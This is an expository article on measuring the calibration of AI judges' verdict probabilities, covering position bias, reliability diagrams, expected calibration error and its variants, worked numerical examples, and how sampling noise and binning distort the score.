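# Calibration of judge verdict probabilities: reliability diagrams, expected calibration error and the effect of averaging over presentation order

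## What a judge's verdict probability is, and what calibration asks of it

In AI research, a judge is a person or a language model that compares candidate answers to a question and decides which is correct or which is better. Many judges also give a probability for their verdict. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the judge is correct. When a calibrated judge gives verdicts at 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Language models now do much of the comparing that human raters once did. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

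A judge might read a question and two answers, A first and then B, and give a probability of 0.8 that A is the correct answer. The judge might then read the same question with B first and give A a probability of 0.6.

The *verdict* is the answer the judge prefers, here A in both orders. The *verdict probability* of A is 0.8 in the first order and 0.6 in the second. If exactly one answer is correct, B gets the remaining 0.2 and 0.4. *Confidence*, written $q$, is the verdict probability of the preferred answer, so with two answers it lies between 0.5 and 1. If A had received only 0.4 in the second order, the judge would have preferred B with confidence 0.6. The pair would then be a *flip*, meaning that the preferred answer changes with the order.

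Checking any of these numbers requires a *correctness label*, a record from outside the judge of which answer is right. Some benchmarks have objective labels. JudgeBench, for example, pairs a correct response with an incorrect one on problems in mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. Open-ended chat has no objectively right answer, so *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses the majority preference of human annotators instead. Under that label, a confidence of 0.8 is an estimated 80% chance that the verdict agrees with the majority, which is different from being right.

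### Why position matters

Prompts usually label answers by position, so the first answer is "A" whatever it contains. When the order is reversed, a preference for the answer originally labelled "A" therefore appears as a probability on "B". Any comparison of the two orders must first match their probabilities to the same underlying answer, as *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, write $p_1(x, y)$ for the probability that a judge gives to the first answer when $x$ comes before $y$. If order made no difference, the two readings of a pair would satisfy

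$$p_1(A, B) = 1 - p_1(B, A).$$

In the example, the left side is 0.8. B came first in the second reading and got 0.4, so the right side is 0.6. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines position bias as the failure of this equality. One pair cannot establish a general tendency, though. A judge has a *position bias* in the fuller sense if, across many pairs, it favours answers because of their position.

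*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested whether the difference could be due to randomness in the judge's output, using four small open models set to produce their most likely output every time. On 100 pairs, a second reading in the same order changed no verdicts, while a reading in the reversed order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. On the full set of 534 JudgeBench pairs, the flip rate ranged from 32% to 50%.

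These rates vary with the judge and the pairs being judged. Zheng and colleagues tested early models on pairs of very similar answers written by the same model, and even GPT-4 gave consistent results on only 65% of them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that 25% of judgments by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% by Llama3-8B-Instruct were inconsistent. Li and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers changed GPT-6's verdict on only 1.5% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, and 0.9% of pairs from JudgeBench. For JEV, a cheap hosted judge that returns label probabilities and no text, the figures were 3.7% and 11.1%.

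The direction of the bias varies too. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of training on preferences from an AI labeller, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the first slot in 94% of the cases where it chose the same slot in both orders. The smallest chose the second slot in 99% of such cases. People show order effects as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, although they were judging debate speeches, not two finished answers.

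If one answer in a pair is correct, a judge that flips its verdict when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy on such pairs over both orders is therefore exactly 50%, whatever confidence it reports. A judge that reports 0.9 both times is overconfident by 0.4 on those pairs. Its verdicts at 0.9 can still be calibrated overall, but only if its accuracy on the stable pairs at that confidence is above 90%. In a single order, accuracy on flipping pairs need not be 50%. Shaik and colleagues measured it at 47–51%, compared with 60–69% on the rest.

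### Three sources of the number

The first source is the model's *token probabilities*. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Where the next token is the verdict, Badshah and colleagues take the logits of the two letters and normalise them:

$$p(\text{"A"}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}.$$

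A logit lead of 1.39 for "A" over "B" gives "A" a probability of 0.8, and a lead of 0.41 gives it 0.6. Judge setups usually keep only the more likely letter and discard the probability.

Written reasoning changes what the token probability means. If the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict letter, the probability of that letter depends on the reasoning, which has usually settled the verdict already. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of the verdict distribution with and without such reasoning. When GPT-4o ranked RewardBench pairs, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, which means near-certainty on almost every pair.

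The second source is a *stated* probability, which the judge writes out as a number. This works for closed models whose token probabilities are hidden, and it is the natural method for people. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) entered probabilities such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and their score depended on the probability they gave the correct answer. Studies ask for the probability in different ways. Shaik and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 before the verdict, while Li and colleagues asked models for a probability on every allowed label and took the largest as $q$.

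The third source is *agreement* among several judgments. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, ran the same judge ten times with some randomness in its sampling and used the share of runs that chose an answer as the confidence in it, so the confidence can only change in steps of a tenth. Jung and colleagues instead use five prompts, each with five example preferences chosen to imitate a different annotator, and average the five resulting probabilities to get the verdict probability. Some such variation is essential. The judges in Shaik and colleagues' control repeated every verdict exactly, so agreement among plain repeats would have given a confidence of 1 on all 100 pairs, including the ones that flipped.

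The three numbers are not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. Studies disagree on which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result could change with the method of comparison even when the answers stayed the same. A claim that a judge is calibrated is therefore incomplete without the source of its probabilities.

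### The definition of calibration

A judge is calibrated if, for every confidence $q$ that it reports,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid q) = q.$$

The left side is the accuracy among all verdicts with that confidence. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, explain the idea with a weather forecaster who gives a 0.7 chance of rain. The weather on that one day can't show whether 0.7 was the right number, but we can check whether it rained on about 70% of all the days with that forecast.

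Calibration is a property of a whole collection of verdicts, so the judge in the opening example can be calibrated even though it gives the same pair 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other. Its 0.8 verdicts may still be right 80% of the time, and its 0.6 verdicts 60% of the time. But the discrepancy does show that at least one of the two numbers reflects something besides the content of the answers.

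The formula above concerns the *preferred* answer. A judge can also be calibrated about whether the first answer wins, which means that the first answer is correct 80% of the time when the judge gives it 0.8, and 20% of the time when the judge gives it 0.2. A judge can be calibrated about the preferred answer but not about the first. Suppose a judge reads 200 pairs, with the correct answer first in exactly half, and reports a confidence of 0.8 every time.

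| Judge prefers | Verdicts | Correct | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 120 | 90 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Second answer | 80 | 70 | 0.8 | 87.5% |
| Either | 200 | 160 | 0.8 | 80% |

The judge is perfectly calibrated on the bottom row, but the probabilities it gives the first answer are too high. When it gives the first answer 0.8, that answer is correct 75% of the time, and when it gives the first answer 0.2, that answer is correct in 10 of 80 cases, or 12.5%. Pooling the two rows hides this position bias because overconfidence in one cancels underconfidence in the other.

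With two answers, calibration on "the first answer wins" is stricter than calibration on confidence, and any judge that has the first also has the second. Verdicts at confidence $q$ consist of cases where the first answer got probability $q$ and cases where it got $1 - q$. If the judge is calibrated on the first answer winning, its accuracy is $q$ in both sets, and so also when they are combined.

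Gupta and Ramdas make the general version of this argument for classifiers with many labels. In their example, a model reports 0.6 confidence for two diagnoses and is right 60% of the time overall, but 20% of the time for one diagnosis and 100% for the other. They propose checking calibration separately for each predicted label, since whoever receives the confidence also sees the prediction. They found the same problem in a real image classifier. Its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 looked almost perfectly calibrated as a group, but accuracy was about 20% when it predicted one class and 90% when it predicted another.

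Judges show milder forms of it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares a judge's stated probability that answer A wins with how often A did win, over 490 pairs. In the top fifth of the scale, the judge gave A 0.88 on average, and A won 76% of the time. In the bottom fifth, it gave A 0.17, or B 0.83, and B won 88% of the time. The judge was therefore overconfident when it strongly preferred A and slightly underconfident when it strongly preferred B. Checking only its confidence in the preferred answer would have let these errors partly cancel out.

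### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is distinct from accuracy. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is better calibrated than one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.99. Raising accuracy also doesn't reliably improve calibration. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges with and without special training for the job had similar calibration, although their accuracy differed.

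A calibrated judge's confidence may still fail to separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the case of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of verdicts that are wrong. The ability to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones is called *discrimination*. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Three invented judges, each right on 70 of 100 pairs, show that a judge can have one property without the other. The last column is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better.

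| Confidence reported | Correct verdicts | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on all 100 | 70 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 on 50, 0.50 on 50 | 45 and 25 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 on 50, 0.59 on 50 | 45 and 25 | No | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The third judge is the second judge with 0.09 added to every confidence. This leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the verdicts, but the judge is no longer calibrated. It still gets a better Brier score than the calibrated judge that always reports 0.7, because the Brier score rewards both calibration and ranking.

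Statisticians met this problem in weather forecasting decades ago. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) contrasts a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain with one who gives only 0% or 100% and is never wrong. Both can be calibrated, but only the second is useful. Researchers call this difference refinement or sharpness, and the Brier score splits into one term for calibration and one for sharpness. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated.

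### Who uses the number

Some users want to save money or human effort. Jung and colleagues let a cheap model judge first, accept its verdict when its confidence clears a threshold, and send the remaining comparisons to a stronger model. Li and colleagues do the same with JEV and GPT-6. How well this sorting works depends on the judge's discrimination, but users can take the threshold at face value only if the judge is calibrated. Verdicts accepted at 0.9 and above will then be right at least 90% of the time, whereas those from a miscalibrated judge may be right much less often.

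Other researchers use the probability as a training reward. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a debating model's reward was the judge's confidence in the side it defended, times a constant. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimates whether a single answer is correct. The researchers present the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, average the results, adjust the average with a fitted curve and use the outcome as the reward, with no answer key. Because these schemes apply no threshold, any error in the judge's probability changes the reward. A debater defending answer A in the opening example would receive a third more reward in one order than in the other for the same speech, and an overconfident judge would give some wrong answers close to the full reward.

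## Building a reliability diagram and computing expected calibration error

Calibration concerns verdicts that share exactly the same confidence, but a test set rarely contains more than a few at any one value. If a judge evaluates 500 pairs and its token probabilities have several decimal places, most confidence values occur only once, and accuracy at such a value can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers therefore group verdicts of similar confidence into *bins* and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A *reliability diagram* plots these comparisons, and *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy into a single number.

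A reliability diagram doesn't need bins when a judge's probabilities take only a few values, a case that *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* describes as straightforward. For example, a judge whose confidence is the majority share of ten repeated runs can only report 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.0, so each of the six values can form its own group.

### Drawing the diagram

The starting point is a set of $N$ verdicts with correctness labels.

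1. For each verdict, record the confidence $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the preferred answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
2. Sort the verdicts by confidence.
3. Cut the sorted list into bins.
4. In each bin $b$, average the confidences to get $\text{conf}_b$ and the outcomes to get $\text{acc}_b$, the bin's accuracy.
5. Plot one point per bin, with $\text{conf}_b$ on the horizontal axis and $\text{acc}_b$ on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.
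6. Add an error bar to each point and show how many verdicts each bin holds.

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits the diagram to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. Many early versions placed each marker at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean confidence. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that this can move a point by up to half the bin's width. Suppose every verdict in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has a confidence of 0.99, and 99% are correct. A marker at the bin's centre, 0.95, would lie 0.04 above the diagonal, making a perfectly calibrated judge look underconfident.

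For the error bars, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, use the standard error of a proportion:

$$\text{SE}_b = \sqrt{\frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b}},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in the bin. It is never more than $0.5/\sqrt{n_b}$, which is 0.05 for a bin of 100 and 0.25 for a bin of four. The formula breaks down when every verdict in a small bin is correct. The bar then has zero length, although three correct verdicts out of three are quite compatible with a true accuracy of 70%.

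The formula also treats the bins and their mean confidences as fixed, although a new sample of verdicts would change both. The survey describes a more accurate method, *consistency resampling*. The analyst repeatedly resamples the confidences with replacement, simulates outcomes for a calibrated judge at those confidences, and records the range of accuracies in each bin. A point outside its bin's range is hard to explain by chance.

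A point's position doesn't show how many verdicts it represents, and a point far from the diagonal may represent three or 300. Researchers therefore write the counts next to the markers, scale the markers by count, or put a histogram of confidence beside the diagram.

### Reading it

A point below the diagonal means the judge is overconfident in that bin. If mean confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.7, the point lies 0.2 below the line. A point above the diagonal means the judge is underconfident, because it is right more often than its confidence implies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) includes reliability diagrams for two image classifiers. A small network of an older design stayed close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had confidence far above its accuracy.

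This way of reading the diagram works only if the horizontal axis shows confidence in the *preferred* answer. But the original two-class diagram, which *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes, shows the probability of one fixed class. For a judge, that could be the probability that the first answer is correct, which runs from 0 to 1. If the judge gives the first answer an average probability of 0.2 in one bin, and that answer is correct 30% of the time, the point lies above the diagonal. Yet the judge was overconfident, because it gave the second answer 0.8 on average and that answer was correct only 70% of the time. Overconfidence therefore puts points above the diagonal in the left half of this diagram and below it in the right half.

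### The formula and its origin

ECE takes the vertical distance from each point to the diagonal and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

A bin with 30 of 100 verdicts and a gap of 0.1 therefore adds 0.03 to the ECE. The best possible ECE is 0. Papers often report ECE as a percentage, and Guo and colleagues found values of 4–10% for most of the image and text classifiers they tested. On the same image dataset, the small older network scored 4.85% and the 110-layer one scored 16.53%.

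The usual citation for ECE is Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), although they had already defined it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). For two-class problems, they compared the average probability of the positive class with the fraction of positive cases in each of ten bins. Guo and colleagues popularised a different version for classifiers with many classes, which compares confidence in the predicted class with accuracy in each of 15 equal-width bins. According to Chatterjee and Barber's *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), ECE is still the most widely used measure of miscalibration.

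The two versions can disagree about the same judge. The judge of 200 pairs in the previous section has an ECE of 0 on confidence. In the version for a fixed class, the 120 verdicts for the first answer have a gap of 0.05 and the 80 for the second have a gap of 0.075. The ECE is then

$$\frac{120}{200}\times 0.05 + \frac{80}{200}\times 0.075 = 0.06.$$

The discrepancy is larger in the two-diagnosis example from Gupta and Ramdas, where ECE is 0 when computed on confidence and 0.4 when computed label by label. Most work on judges uses confidence, and so do the calculations below.

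### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

*Equal-width* bins cover equal ranges of confidence. Ten bins from 0 to 1 are a common choice, but when a judge compares two answers, the preferred answer's probability is never below 0.5. The lower half of the bins stays empty, as Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, so a ten-bin ECE for a pairwise judge uses only five bins. With 15 bins, seven lie entirely below 0.5 and an eighth straddles it. Dividing only the interval from 0.5 to 1 avoids this confusion about the number of bins.

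Confident judges, such as those that write out their reasoning first, also put many of their verdicts in the top bin. Stated confidence clusters on a few values too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common ratings made up 78–92% of the total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 on 68% of questions. These models were answering questions, not comparing answers, but a judge whose ratings clustered in the same way would leave most equal-width bins nearly empty. Its ratings of 95 and 100 would also usually share a bin, so the diagram couldn't show whether verdicts rated 100 were correct more often than those rated 95.

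Round numbers also cause a problem because they often fall exactly on the edge of a bin. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge of each bin, so a confidence of 0.9 goes in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* includes the lower edge, which puts 0.9 in the top bin. If a judge reports 0.9 on a third of its verdicts, this choice determines which bin a third of the data falls in. A verdict at exactly 0.5 drops out of the calculation if the bins start at 0.5 and exclude their lower edges.

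*Equal-mass* bins hold equal numbers of verdicts. Nguyen and O'Connor sort the predictions and start a new bin each time the current one reaches a target size. If the last bin is too small, they merge it with the one before. They adopted this method because their language-processing models gave many probabilities near 0 and 1 and few in between, so equal-width bins in the middle had very wide error bars. Equal-mass bins are narrower where verdicts are more common, so the spacing of the points shows where the judge's confidence is concentrated. No bin is empty, and because each has the same weight, ECE is the unweighted average of the gaps.

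The disadvantage is that a wide bin combines verdicts with quite different confidence. Ties are also a problem, because the boundary between two bins may separate verdicts with identical confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 0.95 and is right on 95 of them, which is perfect calibration. If the verdicts are split into two bins of 50 and all five errors fall in one bin, the accuracies are 90% and 100%, and ECE is 0.05 instead of 0. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, put tied cases in random order, which at least stops the order of the data file from affecting the result. Keeping all tied verdicts in one bin avoids the problem but makes the bins unequal in size.

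### A worked example with twelve verdicts

A judge gives twelve verdicts, eight of them correct. Sorting them by confidence and cutting the list into three equal-mass bins gives this table.

| Verdicts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 wrong, 0.55 right, 0.58 right, 0.61 wrong | 0.565 | 0.50 | 0.065 |
| 0.72 right, 0.78 wrong, 0.85 right, 0.91 right | 0.815 | 0.75 | 0.065 |
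| 0.95 right, 0.96 right, 0.98 wrong, 0.99 right | 0.970 | 0.75 | 0.220 |

All three points lie below the diagonal, so the judge is overconfident in every bin, and most of all at the top. Each bin has a third of the verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{0.065 + 0.065 + 0.22}{3} \approx 0.117.$$

The standard error of accuracy in the top bin is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/4} \approx 0.22$, as large as the gap. The twelve verdicts illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to show that a judge is overconfident.

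Three equal-width bins on the interval from 0.5 to 1 have edges at 0.667 and 0.833. They hold four, two and six verdicts, with gaps of 0.065, 0.25 and 0.107. The gaps differ from those in the table, but ECE is the same:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{4(0.065) + 2(0.25) + 6(0.107)}{12} \approx 0.117.$$

Multiplying each gap by the number of verdicts in its bin gives the bin's *surplus*, the sum of its confidences minus the number of correct verdicts. The surpluses are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.88 in the first binning, and 0.26, 0.50 and 0.64 in the second. Both sets add up to 1.40, because the twelve confidences add up to 9.40 and eight verdicts were correct. Moving the edges only redistributes this total, so ECE is $1.40/12$ either way.

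Five equal-width bins give a different answer.

| Range | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.52 wrong, 0.55 right, 0.58 right | 0.550 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.61 wrong | 0.610 | 0 | +0.61 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.72 right, 0.78 wrong | 0.750 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.85 right | 0.850 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.91 right, 0.95 right, 0.96 right, 0.98 wrong, 0.99 right | 0.958 | 0.80 | +0.79 |

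The surpluses still add up to 1.40, but two of them are now negative, which means the judge is underconfident in those bins. ECE uses absolute values, so it adds 0.35 and 0.15 where the plain sum subtracts them. The total becomes 2.40, and ECE is $2.40/12 = 0.20$. The increase comes entirely from the change of bins. The wrong verdict at 0.61 used to share a bin with the three verdicts below it, where it offset their underconfidence, and it now has its own bin.

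Other ways of cutting the same twelve verdicts give other values.

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.117 |
| Three equal-mass | 0.117 |
| Three equal-width, 0.5 to 1 | 0.117 |
| Four equal-mass | 0.223 |
| Five equal-width, 0.5 to 1 (the same as ten on 0 to 1) | 0.200 |
| Six equal-mass | 0.172 |
| Fifteen equal-width, 0 to 1 | 0.348 |
| Twelve, with one verdict each | 0.365 |

In the last row, each gap is the distance between one confidence and an outcome of 0 or 1. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) define the average of these gaps as a separate measure, instance-level calibration error, and note that it is the limit of equal-mass ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated judge can score badly on it, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. For example, a judge that always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has a gap of 0.2 on four verdicts in five and 0.8 on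 the fifth, an average of 0.32.

### Why ECE can't fall below the overall gap

No row in the table is below 0.117, the difference between the judge's mean confidence, 0.783, and its accuracy, 0.667. This holds for every set of verdicts and every choice of bins. To prove it, write the surplus of bin $b$ as

$$S_b = \sum_{i \in b}(q_i - y_i) = n_b(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b).$$

ECE is then the sum of the absolute surpluses divided by $N$. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) uses an equivalent form, with empty bins counting as zero. Every verdict belongs to exactly one bin, so the surpluses add up to $N$ times the difference between mean confidence $\bar q$ and overall accuracy $\bar y$. The absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values, and therefore

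$$|\bar q - \bar y| = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl|\sum_b S_b\Bigr| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_b |S_b| = \text{ECE}.$$

ECE equals the overall gap when no two bins err in opposite directions. Otherwise, let $O$ be the total surplus of the overconfident bins and $U$ the total shortfall of the underconfident ones, both as positive numbers. ECE is $(O+U)/N$ and the overall gap is $|O-U|/N$, so ECE is larger by $2\min(O,U)/N$. With five equal-width bins, $O$ is 1.90 and $U$ is 0.50, so the difference is $2 \times 0.50/12 \approx 0.083$, which accounts for the rise from 0.117 to 0.20.

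The bound is useful when a paper gives only averages. A judge with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has an ECE of at least 0.2, however the verdicts are binned. If mean confidence and accuracy are equal, the bound is zero, but the judge may still be badly overconfident on some verdicts and underconfident on others.

The same inequality implies that splitting a bin can never lower ECE. For example, cutting each of the three equal-mass bins in half raises ECE from 0.117 to 0.172. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a general version, in which the true ECE after binning never exceeds the true ECE without binning. But using more bins can still lower ECE if the new bins don't come from splitting the old ones. In the example, six equal-mass bins give a lower ECE than four because some edges of the four bins are not edges of the six.

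Merging also explains why the judge of 200 pairs had a lower ECE on confidence than on the first answer's probability, since confidence pools its two groups. In general, ECE on confidence can't exceed ECE on the first answer's probability if the bins for that probability are symmetric around 0.5 and each confidence bin combines one mirrored pair of those bins.

ECE does not show the direction of miscalibration. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that a positive value can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of the two. Sumler and colleagues describe a signed version that drops the absolute value, so that overconfidence counts as negative and underconfidence as positive. They warn that opposite errors can cancel and recommend using it alongside ECE. By the algebra above, the cancellation is complete, and the signed version equals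 accuracy minus mean confidence for any choice of bins, which is −0.117 in every row of the table. An analyst can therefore compute it without bins and compare its absolute value with ECE. ECE is larger if some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, and the two are equal otherwise.

### Maximum and root-mean-square versions

*Maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues defined it together with ECE, and Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses where the worst case matters most. Bins with few verdicts can affect it heavily. In the example, it is 0.22 with three equal-mass bins and 0.61 with five equal-width bins, and the 0.61 comes entirely from one wrong verdict.

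The *root-mean-square* version squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights as ECE and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Nguyen and O'Connor use it, as does *AugMix* (2019), with bins of 100 predictions. The root-mean-square value is 0.138 for the three equal-mass bins and 0.239 for the five equal-width ones. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove that the overall gap is no larger than ECE, which is no larger than the root-mean-square version, which is no larger than the maximum gap. For the three equal-mass bins, these values are 0.117, 0.117, 0.138 and 0.22. Chatterjee and Barber leave out the square root but still call the result a form of ECE, which is 0.019 for the same bins.

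## Sampling noise, binning and what the error score leaves out

The judge in the twelve-verdict example had an ECE of 0.117 with three equal-mass bins. A perfectly calibrated judge that reported the same twelve confidences would score about 0.14 on average. It could never score zero, because the accuracy in a bin of four verdicts can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and one bin has a mean confidence of 0.565. A measured ECE therefore reflects both miscalibration and sampling noise, and it means little unless we know how large an ECE noise alone would produce.

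### The noise floor

Suppose a calibrated judge gives $n_b$ verdicts in a bin, all with confidence $c$. The accuracy in the bin varies from sample to sample around $c$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n_b}$. The gap between accuracy and confidence is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and over many samples it averages zero. But ECE uses the absolute gap, so deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore

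$$E\,|\text{acc}_b - c| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n_b}} = \sqrt{\frac{2c(1-c)}{\pi n_b}}.$$

The *noise floor* is the average of these gaps over the bins, weighted by their counts. It is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated judge would get on average. With ten equal-mass bins and similar confidence in each, the formula gives these values.

| Verdicts | Verdicts per bin | Floor at $c = 0.7$ | Floor at $c = 0.9$ |
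|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.058 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The normal approximation is good enough even for small bins. For ten verdicts at 0.7, it gives 0.116, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.112. Halving the floor requires four times as many verdicts or a quarter as many bins.

The floor is lower when most verdicts fall into a few bins. If all 100 verdicts at 0.7 fell into one bin, the floor would be 0.037 instead of 0.116. It also falls as confidence approaches 1, because a calibrated judge makes few errors there and its accuracy varies little.

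Both effects appear in Khan and Misri's *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026). They tested Laya, a model that gives a probability to each option on a list, on synthetic questions labeled by another language model. For each type of question, they kept Laya's confidences and simulated outcomes 300 times as if those confidences were perfectly calibrated. They then recorded the ECE that only 5% of the simulations exceeded.

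| Question type | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | 95th percentile if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five options | 681 | 0.633 | 68.7% | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Eleven or more options | 270 | 0.947 | 72.2% | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Ratings | 89 | 0.667 | 58.4% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.843 | 96.0% | 0.154 | 0.195 |

An ECE of 0.154 on 25 questions is well within the range of chance, while 0.054 on 681 questions is just outside it. The upper limit of that range is lower for the 270 questions with many options than for the 681 with few, despite the smaller sample, because most of the 270 confidences are close to 1.

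Subtracting the floor from a measured ECE doesn't recover the true error. Suppose a bin has ten verdicts and a true accuracy of 0.7. If confidence is also 0.7, the true gap is zero, but the exact expected value of the measured gap is 0.112. At a confidence of 0.8, the true gap is 0.1 and the expected measured gap is 0.136. At 0.9, they are 0.2 and 0.206. Noise inflates the measured gap most when the true gap is zero, because when the true gap is large, the measured gap has the same sign as the true gap in nearly every sample. The floor for ten verdicts at 0.8 is 0.097, and subtracting it from 0.136 would leave 0.039, less than half the true gap of 0.1.

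Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations based on real image classifiers. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten classifiers, generated artificial data from those curves, and compared the measured error with the true error, which they could calculate. The upward bias grew as the true error shrank. In a separate simulation, they estimated how much data it takes to detect miscalibration reliably with a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 samples, the true error had to exceed 10% to be detected, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples. These simulations used the root-mean-square version of the error and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the limits for a judge would differ somewhat. But they suggest that a test set of about 500 pairs can reveal only fairly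 large miscalibration.

### Bins that hide error

Binning also causes a bias in the opposite direction, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel, however much data there is. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

Their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows a milder form of the problem. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured its remaining error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice as high. Noise can't easily explain the increase, because even 100 bins would have held 250 images each.

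ECE tends to be too high when a small test set is split into many bins, and too low when a large test set is split into few. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size. That number also depends on the distribution of confidence and on the true relationship between confidence and accuracy, which is what the analyst is trying to measure, so no fixed number of bins is right for every judge.

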